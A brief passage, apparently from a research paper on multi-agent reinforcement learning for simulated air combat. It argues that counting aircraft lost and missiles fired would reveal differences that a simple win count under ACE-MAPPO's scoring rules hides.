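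Counting the aircraft lost and missiles fired in each win would show differences that even a fair count of wins leaves out. Under ACE-MAPPO's rules, for example, a team that destroys both opponents and loses one of its own aircraft gets the same result as a team that loses none.
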